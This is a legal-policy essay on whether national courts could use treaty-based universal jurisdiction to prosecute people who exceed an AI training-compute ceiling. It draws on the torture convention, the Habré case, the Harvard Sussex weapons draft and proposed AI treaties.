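# Universal jurisdiction in national courts as a substitute for an international AI tribunal

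## Universal jurisdiction and the AI offence it would enforce

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try a crime committed outside its territory, by and against foreigners. A German court relies on it when it tries a Syrian official for torturing Syrians in Damascus. States first claimed the power against pirates. After the Second World War they extended it to genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and torture.

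Since 2023 researchers have drafted treaties that would forbid the largest AI training runs, the long computations that turn data into a working model. No state has signed one. If states did, and made breaching the ban a crime, there would be no international court to try the people responsible. The crime, an AI development offence, would consist of training or building an AI system that a treaty forbids. Because it is hypothetical, any account of its prosecution is a projection from other crimes. But some national courts have long experience of trying foreigners for what they did abroad. Whether such courts could enforce an AI treaty depends first on their legal grounds for jurisdiction, and then on what the treaty would require them to punish.

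### The ordinary grounds of jurisdiction

Before a court can try someone, its state needs a ground for applying its criminal law to that person's conduct. The most common ground is territory. A state may punish crimes committed within its borders, whoever commits them, and the police, witnesses and most of the evidence are usually there too. If a crime crosses a border, as when someone in one state shoots a person in another, both states can claim the case.

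A state may also try its own nationals for crimes they commit abroad. France can try a French citizen for a killing in Brazil. Countries in the continental European tradition use this basis for jurisdiction widely, partly because many of them refuse to extradite their own citizens. Britain and the United States use it for fewer offences.

The victim's nationality is a more contested ground for jurisdiction. In 1886 Mexico arrested an American editor named Cutting for a libel he had published in Texas against a Mexican citizen. Mexican law allowed its courts to try offences committed against Mexicans anywhere in the world. The United States protested that no foreign country could punish an American for an act in the United States, and Mexico released Cutting after the complainant dropped the matter. States have since accepted this ground, mainly for terrorism, and the United States itself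 now uses it against people who kill Americans abroad.

Lawyers usually add a fourth ground, the protective principle, for acts abroad that threaten the state's security or basic functions, such as espionage or counterfeiting its currency. All four grounds require some connection between the crime and the state that tries it, but universal jurisdiction does not.

### Universal jurisdiction by custom and by treaty

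One of the two legal sources of universal jurisdiction is custom, meaning what states generally do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. The Federal Judicial Center's *Universal Jurisdiction*, a guide from the research agency of the US federal courts, dates the doctrine's growth to the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, when it was aimed at piracy on the high seas. Any state that caught pirates could try them, because they operated where no state was sovereign and their home states would often have left them unpunished.

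The usual justification is different for the core international crimes (genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression). These crimes happen on some state's territory, often on that state's orders, and the argument is that they are grave enough to concern every state when the nearest one will not act. According to the Federal Judicial Center, more than three quarters of UN members let their courts use universal jurisdiction over at least one of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and torture. Fewer include aggression. Prosecutions under universal jurisdiction are few. In 2024, 16 countries brought 36 new prosecutions, and courts handed down 27 convictions. For most of the core crimes, customary international law permits a state to prosecute but does not require it to.

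Customary law would do little to establish universal jurisdiction over an AI development offence. No state has ever prosecuted one, so there is no state practice to support a customary rule. The older justifications for universal jurisdiction also fit badly. Unlike a pirate ship, a data centre stands on the territory of a state with working courts, and a training run may finish without having hurt anybody, which is not true of a massacre. For anyone who thinks the run endangers all of humanity, that danger is grave enough, but states would have to share the belief and act on it for some time before it became law.

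The other source is a treaty, which can create the power without waiting for custom. Treaty-based universal jurisdiction usually covers suspects whom a party (a state that has joined the treaty) finds on its territory and does not extradite. The standard model is the United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984, which has more than 170 parties. Each party must make torture a crime in its own law and take jurisdiction over torture committed on its territory or by its nationals. It may also take jurisdiction over torture of its nationals. It must take jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory whom it does not extradite, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the torture took place. When a party finds such a suspect, it must take the person into custody if the circumstances warrant it, make a preliminary inquiry, and inform the states with a closer connection to the case.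 It must then either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, who decide on it as they would on any serious crime. Lawyers call this last step the duty to prosecute or extradite (*aut dedere aut judicare*).

Two features of the model matter for AI. First, the duty begins when the suspect arrives, so the treaty has a built-in presence requirement and a party need not pursue suspects abroad. Second, states can hold one another to the duty. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, lived for years in Senegal while Belgium asked for his extradition. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled that Senegal had broken the torture convention and had to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him. Senegal set up special chambers in its courts, and in 2016 Habré became the first former head of state convicted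 under universal jurisdiction, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

Treaties also apply the model to crimes other than atrocities. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply a version of it to the worst war crimes, but a 1970 convention does much the same for aircraft hijacking, and in 1974 Sierra Leone passed two laws that let its courts try hijackers wherever the hijacking happened. States treated hijacking this way because it was dangerous, crossed borders easily and left suspects in countries with no link to the flight. An AI development offence would resemble hijacking more than genocide. The closest model may be the draft convention on biological and chemical weapons from the Harvard Sussex Program, a group of arms-control scholars, since it turns a ban on states into a crime for individuals.

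### Why the International Criminal Court cannot do it

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, aggression and offences against its own proceedings. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, defines these crimes, and a prosecutor cannot add to them. Training a large model meets none of the definitions. Crimes against humanity come nearest, but they consist of acts such as murder or enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, and training a model is not such an attack. The court could try a commander for a war crime committed with an AI system, but its members would have to amend the statute before it could try anyone for AI development itself. Even then, the court could not try the new crime if it was committed on the territory, or by a national, of a member that had rejected the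 amendment. The United States and China, where most advanced AI development takes place, are not members.

The lawyer Oscar Pearce accepts most of this but still finds the ICC useful. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, his February 2025 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, considers a treaty capping the computing power that developers may use. Writers on such treaties tend to look to nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for models of enforcement. Pearce objects that weapons treaties mostly regulate states, whereas private companies and individual researchers are likely to do the AI work. The ICC is the leading example of international enforcement against individuals, so the drafters of an AI treaty ought to study it.

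They could borrow the ICC's principle of complementarity, under which the court acts only when states are unwilling or unable to prosecute. They could also borrow its detailed rules on cooperation between states, since a single breach might involve a company in one country, staff in another and chips in a third. Pearce also wants them to learn from the political disputes over the court's legitimacy. He concedes that the ICC tries human beings, while the likely offenders in AI are corporations, and that its crimes may strike people as far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development. He also thinks it politically improbable that states would put such development under an international criminal court.

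That concession strengthens the case for looking at national courts. Pearce's main reason for studying the ICC, that the offenders would be private persons, applies equally to a court in Paris or Berlin, and a treaty that uses existing courts need not wait for states to agree on a new one. Criminal trials are less suited to his other worry, a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" in which a corporation develops AI unlawfully in one country and earns money from it in another. Imprisoning an executive would not take the product off the market. A treaty would need fines or market bans for that. Pearce cites the European Union's AI Act, with its fine of 35 million euros for prohibited AI systems, as the nearest thing to a penalty regime.

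### What the proposed AI treaties say about punishment

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers believe that a superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), sets out fifteen articles with a commentary. The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ceiling is 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty.

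These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP, three times what they would allow. They chose the ceiling to leave a margin, because algorithms improve each year and get more capability out of the same computation.

The training ban binds states. Each party promises not to conduct such runs and not to permit anyone within its jurisdiction to conduct them, and a party that discovers one must report it and halt it. The article on training prescribes no punishment for the person who ordered the run. Penalties appear later, in the rules on research, which require each party to have a domestic agency impose proportionate penalties that deter "domestic researchers and organizations" from restricted research, such as work on much more efficient training methods. Each party must also amend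 its statutes where necessary. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that the penalties may have to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for disclosing nuclear secrets.

So a party could fully implement the penalty clause without making an oversized training run a crime. It would also have no reason to arrest a visiting foreigner, because the clause covers only domestic researchers. The annotated web version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limit. In its Article VIII, which covers research, each party undertakes to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction".

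A footnote in both the paper and the web version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, goes further, suggesting that parties might explore expanding the concept of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". If states took this up, many could add the offence to statutes on crimes against humanity that their national courts already apply. But the idea is only one sentence long, and its wording would exclude most developers. A prosecutor would have to prove an intention that hardly anyone in the industry admits to, and the head of an AI company would say, probably sincerely, that the system was meant to benefit people. A crime defined by the size of the training run would be far easier to prove, but the footnote does not propose one.

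The draft relies on pressure between states to deal with violators. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists the responses to an attempt at superintelligence as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military action. The list does not include arrests or trials, and visa bans would make both harder in states whose courts can act only on suspects who are present, because such a state would be keeping out the executive it wanted to try.

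Other proposals also lack a criminal clause. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global cap on computing power, also set at 10^24 FLOP. Parties would prohibit development above the cap, take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and impose their own regulations on developers under their jurisdiction. They would report to the Security Council anyone they suspected of building highly dangerous systems. The draft creates no crime and no duty to prosecute or extradite.

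Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed this draft alongside other proposals made since 2023. They compared the thresholds, the rules for models and companies, the form of the agreement, and five supporting processes (building scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives), which do not include criminal prosecution. The treaty they recommend would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause a project with unacceptable risks, but would not punish the people involved. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found much the same in the literature, where the proposed responses to a violation are sanctions, referral to the Security Council, or technical controls that would let states switch off one another's AI chips.

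The drafters have a fair reason for this, because they want to stop a dangerous system before it exists and a trial comes afterwards. If they are right about the danger, a conviction two years after the training run would do little good except as a deterrent. An executive who expects to go to prison or lose the freedom to travel may not approve the run. None of the drafts includes an estimate of how strong that effect would be.

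### Where punishment at home fails

Leaving penalties to each party works as long as the developer's own government wants to punish the developer. It can fail in two ways.

The home state may be a party to the treaty and still be unwilling to prosecute. The company may be the country's most valuable, or the government may have quietly encouraged the training run. MIRI's draft has a dispute procedure that gives a state five days to respond to an inquiry. An Executive Council oversees the procedure. It initially consists of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. If the unwilling government were one of those two, it could block a decision against itself, and the other would be left to impose sanctions, or worse, on its own.

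The home state may instead be a non-party, which owes the parties nothing and may have no law against the run. Scher and colleagues expect to deal with such states by denying them chips, and the first article of their draft obliges parties to assist, or at least not to impede, "reasonable measures" against development in non-party states. A party that arrested a foreign developer could argue that this was a reasonable measure. But a criminal court would look for an offence in its own country's law and an express ground of jurisdiction over the accused, and the draft provides neither.

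Treaty-based universal jurisdiction could fill part of this gap by letting any state party try a developer who entered its territory, even if the developer's home government objected. It would not help with developers who never travelled abroad.

How much this matters depends on which states stay out. Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China all join, and that the states outside have much less capacity to build advanced AI. MIRI's draft starts from an agreement between the United States and China. In either scenario the non-parties are minor AI powers, and pressure from the great powers might be enough without universal jurisdiction. Universal jurisdiction would face a much harder test if a leading AI power stayed outside, which is easy to imagine at the end of 2026.

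### The diplomacy of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to conclude a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement sets no ceiling on training and attaches no criminal penalty to the compact. Britain also has no dedicated AI statute that could serve as a model, because the government is putting the international agreement first, as Business Quarter's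 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported.

The plan needs the support of the United States and China, according to *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Both governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to their statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according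 to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

None of this amounts to a limit on development, which the United States openly opposes. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed regulation that would control or stifle it. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he said, as quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety the same week. The American position might change, for example after a serious accident, but for now an AI treaty with criminal penalties would probably begin without the United States.

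### The example case

Suppose a treaty enters into force without the United States. It forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI's draft does. Unlike that draft, it makes the individuals responsible for a breach criminally liable and requires every party to prosecute or extradite them. France is a party and has written the offence into its own law. An American company carries out a run of 5×10^26 FLOP at a data centre in Texas, where no law forbids it. The head of the company, an American citizen who approved the run, later arrives in Paris.

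The run is 500 times the treaty's ceiling and twenty times 2.5×10^25 FLOP, the highest threshold for an outright ban in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, so the case does not depend on exactly how one counts operations. The run also could not happen by accident. Scher and colleagues give the speed of an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, as 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 of them would need nearly four months to complete the run.

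France has none of the ordinary grounds for jurisdiction. The run took place in Texas and the suspect is American. No French citizen is a victim, because the offence was complete when the run passed the ceiling, before the model had harmed anyone. A French prosecutor might try the protective principle, arguing that a superintelligence built in Texas would threaten France as much as Texas. But this would extend a rule meant for spying and forgery to a danger that every country shares equally. Every country could then claim jurisdiction on the same ground, which would amount to universal jurisdiction.

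The remaining option is a treaty. The French code of criminal procedure already lists several international conventions, including the torture convention, and allows French courts to try anyone present in France for offences those conventions cover, wherever they were committed. Parliament could add an AI treaty to the list, but only if the treaty defined the crime precisely enough for a court to apply.

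## Drafting an offence that every party's courts can try

To try the American executive in Paris, a French court would need a written definition of the crime and a rule giving it jurisdiction over a foreigner. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, and Julian Robinson, an arms-control scholar at the University of Sussex, led the drafting of such a definition and rule for biological and chemical weapons. Their draft for the Harvard Sussex Program never became law. It would have punished people for developing a weapon even if nobody used it, and an AI development offence would have to do the same.

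### The gap in the weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 mainly regulate what states do. Each party must prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the conventions prohibit the party itself from doing. The chemical convention also requires each party to pass criminal laws and apply them to its own nationals abroad. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) points out that neither convention obliges a party to take jurisdiction over a foreigner who committed the offence elsewhere. Neither has rules on extradition. A scientist who had helped one government make anthrax weapons could move to a country that belonged to both conventions, and the courts there might have no power to try the scientist.

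Two treaties of 1998 left the gap open. Both cover using the weapons but not making them. The convention on terrorist bombings also exempts armed forces on official duty, and the Rome Statute covers poison and gas only as war crimes. Prosecutors can sometimes charge a supplier under the law of war crimes. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, an article-by-article guide that Harvard law students helped to write, describes the Dutch prosecution of Frans van Anraat, a Dutchman who knowingly sold Iraq chemicals for its weapons. But he was charged with complicity in war crimes, so the case depended on Iraq having used the weapons.

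### The Harvard Sussex text

Meselson and Robinson began work in 1996. They used seven existing conventions on crimes such as hijacking, hostage-taking and torture as models, and discussed the wording with lawyers and diplomats at workshops. Five people settled the main text in August 1998, including James Crawford of Cambridge, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice.

Article I covers knowingly developing, making, acquiring, keeping or transferring a biological or chemical weapon. It also covers using one, preparing or threatening to use one, building a factory for such weapons, helping or ordering someone else to do these things, and attempting any of them. Ordinary rules on complicity would probably cover the person who gave the order anyway. The *Commentary* says the drafters listed ordering separately because their main aim was to deter people in power. The same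 reason would apply to an AI treaty, since the head of a company approves a training run but does not personally start it.

The word "knowingly" sets a fairly low standard for liability. According to the notes of the *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), Philip Heymann, a former US deputy attorney general, told the other lawyers at Cambridge in May 1998 that the accused must have known what they were doing, but need not have known that it was illegal. Heymann also thought that a company that merely suspected a violation should not be liable.

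Article II softens this with a defence for people who reasonably believed that the convention did not prohibit their conduct. The defence is meant for subordinates who do not know what they are working on. The same article rules out the defences a government scientist would naturally raise, which are that they acted in an official capacity, on a superior's orders, or lawfully under their own country's law. The last of these matters most for AI, because the executive in the example case would first argue that the run was legal in Texas.

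The definitions in Article III depend on purpose. Following the Biological Weapons Convention, the draft treats germs and toxins as weapons if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful uses. Arms-control lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. It covers agents not yet invented, but not vaccine work that uses the same organisms as a weapons programme.

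Under Article IV each party must write the offences into its own criminal law, with penalties that reflect their gravity. Many countries' courts cannot convict anyone on the basis of a treaty alone. Identical offences also help with extradition, because most states will hand over a suspect only for an act that is a crime in both countries. The *Commentary* adds that a sentence of less than a year might leave the offence outside many extradition laws.

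Article V, on jurisdiction, caused the drafters the most trouble. It obliges each party to take jurisdiction on the ordinary grounds, and over anyone who intentionally uses the weapons anywhere. Another paragraph covers suspects in a party's territory whom it does not extradite. Meselson and Robinson understood that paragraph to cover every offence in the draft, including development. According to the *Commentary*, however, a party is required to take universal jurisdiction only over use, though it may also extend its law to foreigners who developed weapons abroad.

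The drafters knew that the paragraph was unclear. In emails he forwarded to a Harvard law student (Meselson 1998, *Draft Convention*), Meselson asked whether a suspect's presence was enough for jurisdiction when the state had no other link to the crime, and whether another state first had to request extradition. Crawford and the South African lawyer John Dugard agreed that there was a case for making this clearer, but advised against changing the paragraph because its wording was standard and going further might mean getting no convention at all. They instead proposed the separate clause on use, which they thought carried little risk of "frightening the horses".

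In an AI treaty, this compromise would leave out the main case. The executive in Paris developed a system but did not use it against anyone, so on the *Commentary*'s reading, a treaty with the same wording would allow France to take jurisdiction but not require it to.

### What the duty to prosecute or extradite requires

The rest of the procedure follows the torture convention closely, starting with an inquiry when a party learns that a suspect may be on its territory. Under Article VI, a suspect in custody may contact representatives of their own state, even if that state is not a party. Article VIII requires parties to prosecute or extradite suspects "without exception whatsoever".

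In Belgium v. Senegal, the International Court of Justice explained what such clauses require. The case concerned Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then fled to Senegal. Senegal had joined the torture convention but had not given its courts jurisdiction over torture committed abroad by foreigners. Victims filed a complaint in Dakar in January 2000 and a judge charged Habré, but an appeal court dismissed the case that July for lack of jurisdiction. In 2005 Belgium, where other victims had complained, requested his extradition. A Senegalese court held that it had no power to rule on such a request against a former head of state. Senegal amended its law in 2007 but then said it needed money for the trial, and Belgium sued in 2009.

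Under the court's judgment of July 2012, a state can breach the convention at several steps. A party must give its courts jurisdiction as soon as the convention binds it. It must open an inquiry as soon as it has reason to suspect someone on its territory. Senegal had such reason by January 2000 at the latest, and it breached the convention first by failing to inquire and again by not submitting the case to its prosecutors within a reasonable time. The court did not accept the gaps in Senegalese law, the shortage of money, or Senegal's referral of the matter to the African Union as excuses.

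In its judgment, the court also answered, for the torture convention, the question that Meselson had put to Crawford and Dugard. The convention lets a state extradite a suspect, but a state that does not do so must submit the case to its prosecutors, even if no other state has requested extradition. Belgium did not have to show any special injury, because every party has a legal interest in the others' compliance. Under a similarly worded AI treaty, any other party could bring a claim if France let the executive leave Paris without an inquiry.

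The duty to prosecute applied only to torture committed after June 1987, when the convention came into force for Senegal, although Habré had taken power five years earlier. An AI treaty would likewise not oblige states to prosecute anyone for a training run that finished before it took effect. Drafters could partly get round this by also forbidding people to keep the resulting model, as the weapons draft does with old stockpiles, because keeping it after the treaty took effect would be a new offence.

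The duty also does not guarantee a trial, because prosecutors may still drop a weak case. At the Cambridge workshop, a British defence official worried about "friendly" prosecutions, in which a state makes only a token effort to prosecute a suspect it would rather protect. Dugard thought the clause too weak for this reason, but saw little alternative to deferring to prosecutors.

Habré received a life sentence in 2016, sixteen years after the first complaint, and Senegal had no usable law for the first seven of those years. An AI treaty could avoid that delay by requiring each state to enact the offence before its membership took effect.

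Belgium could sue Senegal only because the torture convention lets parties take unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice. States may opt out of that clause, and both the United States and China have done so. The Harvard Sussex draft has a similar clause and permits no reservations. If an AI treaty allowed states to opt out, the duty to prosecute or extradite would be hardest to enforce against the governments most likely to resist it.

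### Why the draft never became a treaty

Meselson and Robinson (1998), in *International Criminalization of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, planned to get their text adopted by publishing it, lobbying officials, and then finding states willing to introduce it at the UN General Assembly, whose Sixth Committee negotiates legal texts. The draft came out that December in the Harvard Sussex Program's *CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998). Meselson and Robinson later suggested that the committee might need only a year to agree on a text.

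On 31 January 2002 the Netherlands presented the draft to the European Union's working group on public international law, whose delegations agreed to pass it to their governments. In April Britain listed a convention of this kind among eleven possible measures against biological weapons, and in November the Foreign Office told Parliament that it was ready to see the draft move forward. Progress seems to have stopped there. About six years later, the *Commentary* still named the Netherlands and Britain as the only states that had publicly taken note of the draft. The Bulletin reprinted the text in 2011, but there is still no international law that makes individuals criminally liable for what the two weapons conventions prohibit, according to the Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law*.

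Nobody appears to have formally rejected the draft. Participants in the Cambridge workshop had predicted most of its difficulties. An Australian diplomat warned that governments were tired of new treaties and that developing countries resented norms Western states had written without them. A US Justice Department lawyer said the United States could not yet take a position and the Sixth Committee was busy with two other terrorism treaties. Others expected trouble over nuclear weapons, since a nuclear power could try a foreigner for making nerve gas while its own officials built warheads. An AI treaty that let some governments' laboratories exceed the ceiling would invite the same complaint.

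Walter Krutzsch, who was present at the negotiation of the chemical weapons convention, doubted from the start that a new treaty was the best choice. That convention differs a good deal from the biological weapons convention. It has its own international organisation, while the biological convention does not expressly forbid use of the weapons. Krutzsch feared that merging the two into one list of crimes would create legal problems and give opponents of disarmament an opening.

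In April 2004 the UN Security Council instead adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The resolution contains no rules on jurisdiction or extradition, and it does not cover officials who make weapons for a government. Even so, it probably made a new treaty seem less urgent.

A later Russian proposal met similar doubt. In 2016 Russia asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, for a convention against chemical and biological terrorism. The United States replied that Russia had not persuaded a number of states that there was a legal gap, according to UN Geneva's *conference disarmament opens second part its 2016 session* (2016). UN Geneva (2016) reported the same month that Norway blamed poor implementation of existing treaties. In March 2017 Russia was still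 asking for preparatory talks, according to TASS's *Russia suggests Conference on Disarmament discuss problem of bio and chemical terrorism* (2017). This is only indirect evidence about the Harvard Sussex draft, because the text and sponsor were different and relations between Russia and the West were bad.

Some of these obstacles would not affect an AI treaty. Nobody could object that existing law already covered the subject, and there would be no pair of older conventions to reconcile. But the weapons draft failed to find enough support even though it rested on prohibitions that nearly every state had accepted. That is a reason to put the criminal clauses in the AI treaty itself, as the torture convention does, rather than leave them for a later agreement that may never come. But a government willing to limit training and unwilling to jail violators might then refuse the whole treaty.

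### Treaty offences already in force

While the Harvard Sussex draft made no progress, states agreed on treaties that created narrower offences involving dangerous technology. Each treaty requires its parties to prosecute or extradite suspects, as would the convention on crimes against humanity that states are now negotiating. The treaties differ in the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove.

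The 2005 nuclear terrorism convention makes it a crime to possess radioactive material, or to make or possess a nuclear or radioactive device, with the intent to cause death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. Almost no AI developer would meet such an intent requirement.

A protocol on maritime safety from the same year covers people who ship biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by sea, and the Beijing Convention of 2010 does much the same for aircraft. Carrying explosives is an offence under the protocol only if the accused knows that someone means to use them to kill or do serious damage in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. For a finished weapon, both treaties require only that the accused knows what it is. Both treaties also cover equipment and software that contribute significantly to making such a weapon, if the accused intends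 them for that use.

Both treaties go further with nuclear material. Carrying it is an offence if the accused knows that it is going to a nuclear activity outside international safeguards, the system of inspections that checks for diversion to weapons. This applies even if the buyer only wants to generate electricity. A 2005 amendment to the older convention on protecting nuclear material is simpler and covers anyone who intentionally moves such material across a border "without lawful authority".

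These nuclear offences are a better precedent for AI than the ones aimed at terrorists. They show that states will accept a duty to prosecute or extradite people for evading a system of control, without proof that the accused wished anyone harm. They still differ from an AI development offence because they cover moving material whose dangers everyone accepts. None of them would cover a person who develops a biological weapon in a laboratory on land.

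### The clauses rewritten for AI

Adapted to AI, the central clauses of the Harvard Sussex draft might read like this:

1. A person commits an offence by knowingly carrying out a training run above the treaty's ceiling, by ordering or attempting one, or by knowingly giving one substantial help.
2. The prosecution must prove that the accused knew roughly how large the run was. It need not prove an intention to harm anyone.
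3. It is a defence that the accused reasonably believed that the treaty allowed the run. It is no defence that a government or employer ordered it, or that it was legal where it took place.
4. Each party makes this a crime in its own law, with a sentence long enough to permit extradition.
5. Each party gives its courts jurisdiction over any suspect on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, wherever the run took place, and whether or not another state has requested extradition.
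6. A party that has reason to suspect someone on its territory investigates at once, detains the person if the evidence justifies it, and then either extradites or submits the case to its prosecutors.
7. Any party may take another to the International Court of Justice for failing to do so.

The second clause departs furthest from the weapons draft. Under that draft, a flask of bacteria counts as a weapon only if it is meant for a hostile purpose, and without one there is no crime. OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), an article in the magazine of the chemical weapons inspectorate, insists on "hostile intent" as the test. If an AI treaty kept that test and banned only training with no peaceful justification, it would ban almost nothing. The executive in Paris, for example, trained a model to sell it, which is as peaceful a purpose as making vaccines.

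A numerical ceiling avoids this problem and is easier to apply in different countries. At Cambridge, the Justice Department lawyer worried that judges would disagree about what counted as a peaceful purpose, so that one state would punish what another considered innocent. Courts should disagree much less about whether a run used more than 10^24 FLOP.

Thresholds can be evaded, however. The weapons draft sets no minimum quantity because a minimum would create a "safe harbor" for anyone who deliberately stayed just below it. An AI company could likewise stop slightly short of the ceiling, or divide one large run into several smaller ones. The treaty could count connected runs as one. It could also make it an offence to carry out a smaller run without the required approval, which would cover runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft requires inspectors to agree in advance. That offence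 would closely resemble the offence of moving nuclear material without lawful authority.

States would also probably want to lower a numerical ceiling as algorithms improve. Dugard raised a similar difficulty at Cambridge when others suggested letting periodic conferences update the definition of a biological weapon. Courts may not punish an act that was not a crime when the accused committed it, and a definition that keeps changing may be too vague to convict on. A lower ceiling would therefore have to apply only to later training runs. Some parliaments would have to vote on each change, so the same run might for a time be a crime in France but not in Germany.

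Removing hostile purpose from the offence also weakens the moral case for trying foreigners. Meselson and Robinson wanted courts to treat weapons makers as enemies of all humanity, a phrase lawyers once used for pirates. Few people would say that of an executive who exceeded a computing limit. But Meselson and Robinson also wrote that treaties create international crimes for acts that are "particularly dangerous or abhorrent to all". An AI treaty would have to justify its offence by the danger of the act, as the hijacking treaties partly do, and states would join only if they believed the danger was real.

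The reasonable-belief defence would need the most careful redrafting. The executive could not plausibly deny knowing the size of a run 500 times above the ceiling. But American lawyers might have advised the executive that the treaty did not apply to a US citizen working in Texas, and a judge might well find that belief reasonable until a court had ruled otherwise. The defence would then protect the person the treaty was meant to deter. It would be safer to limit the defence to mistakes of fact, such as an engineer's ignorance of what a cluster was running, and to reliance on written approval from the treaty's inspectors.

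## Suspects from countries that have not joined the treaty

In Paris, the American executive's lawyers would probably begin by arguing that France had no right to try an American, because the United States never joined the treaty and the crime exists only under it. This argument would fail in a torture case, because customary law already lets any state prosecute torture. Custom also covers "certain acts of terrorism", according to the American Law Institute's summary, which is reprinted in Open Casebook's *United States v. Yunis*. But it does not cover an AI development offence, so France would have to rely on the treaty alone.

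### Morris's objection and Scharf's reply

American lawyers argued about this problem around 2000, when states were setting up the ICC. The Rome Statute lets the court try nationals of non-parties for crimes committed on a party's territory. David Scheffer, the US ambassador for war crimes issues, objected that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

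Madeline Morris, a law professor at Duke University, thought Scheffer had put the point too simply, since the Rome Statute imposes no duties on the United States. In *High Crimes and Misconceptions* (2001), she based the objection on rights instead, arguing that under customary law a state has a right not to have its nationals tried without a recognised ground of jurisdiction, and that other states cannot remove that right by a treaty among themselves. Casey and Rivkin (2018) go further, holding that a state's consent is always necessary, though it may consent by staying silent while a new custom develops. More recently, Verfassungsblog (2024) examined a version of the objection in connection with the ICC's jurisdiction over Israeli and Russian nationals.

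Michael Scharf, a former State Department lawyer, answered Scheffer and Morris in the same issue of the journal. In *The ICC's Jurisdiction over the Nationals of Non-Party States* (2001), he pointed out that only parties have to fund the court, hand over suspects or supply evidence. A trial may damage American interests, but in his view the Vienna Convention does not protect a state from that. He also quoted Philippe Kirsch, who chaired the Rome conference, for the principle that people are subject to the criminal law of the places they travel to, including laws that come from treaties.

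Kirsch's principle easily covers what a visitor does after arriving. It applies less clearly to the executive, who broke the ceiling in Texas and only later flew to Paris. France would be applying its law to something an American did in America, which even the ICC could not do without American consent or a referral from the UN Security Council.

Scharf argued more generally from the Lotus case of 1927. A French ship had hit a Turkish one on the high seas, killing Turkish citizens, and Turkey tried the French officer of the watch when he reached a Turkish port. France said that Turkey had to show a legal basis for the trial, but the Permanent Court of International Justice required France to show a rule against it. If this still holds, the United States would have to find a rule that forbids the trial in Paris. Morris did not accept so broad a reading of the case. The Lotus case also differs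 because Turkey was trying someone over the deaths of its own citizens, which France would not be doing.

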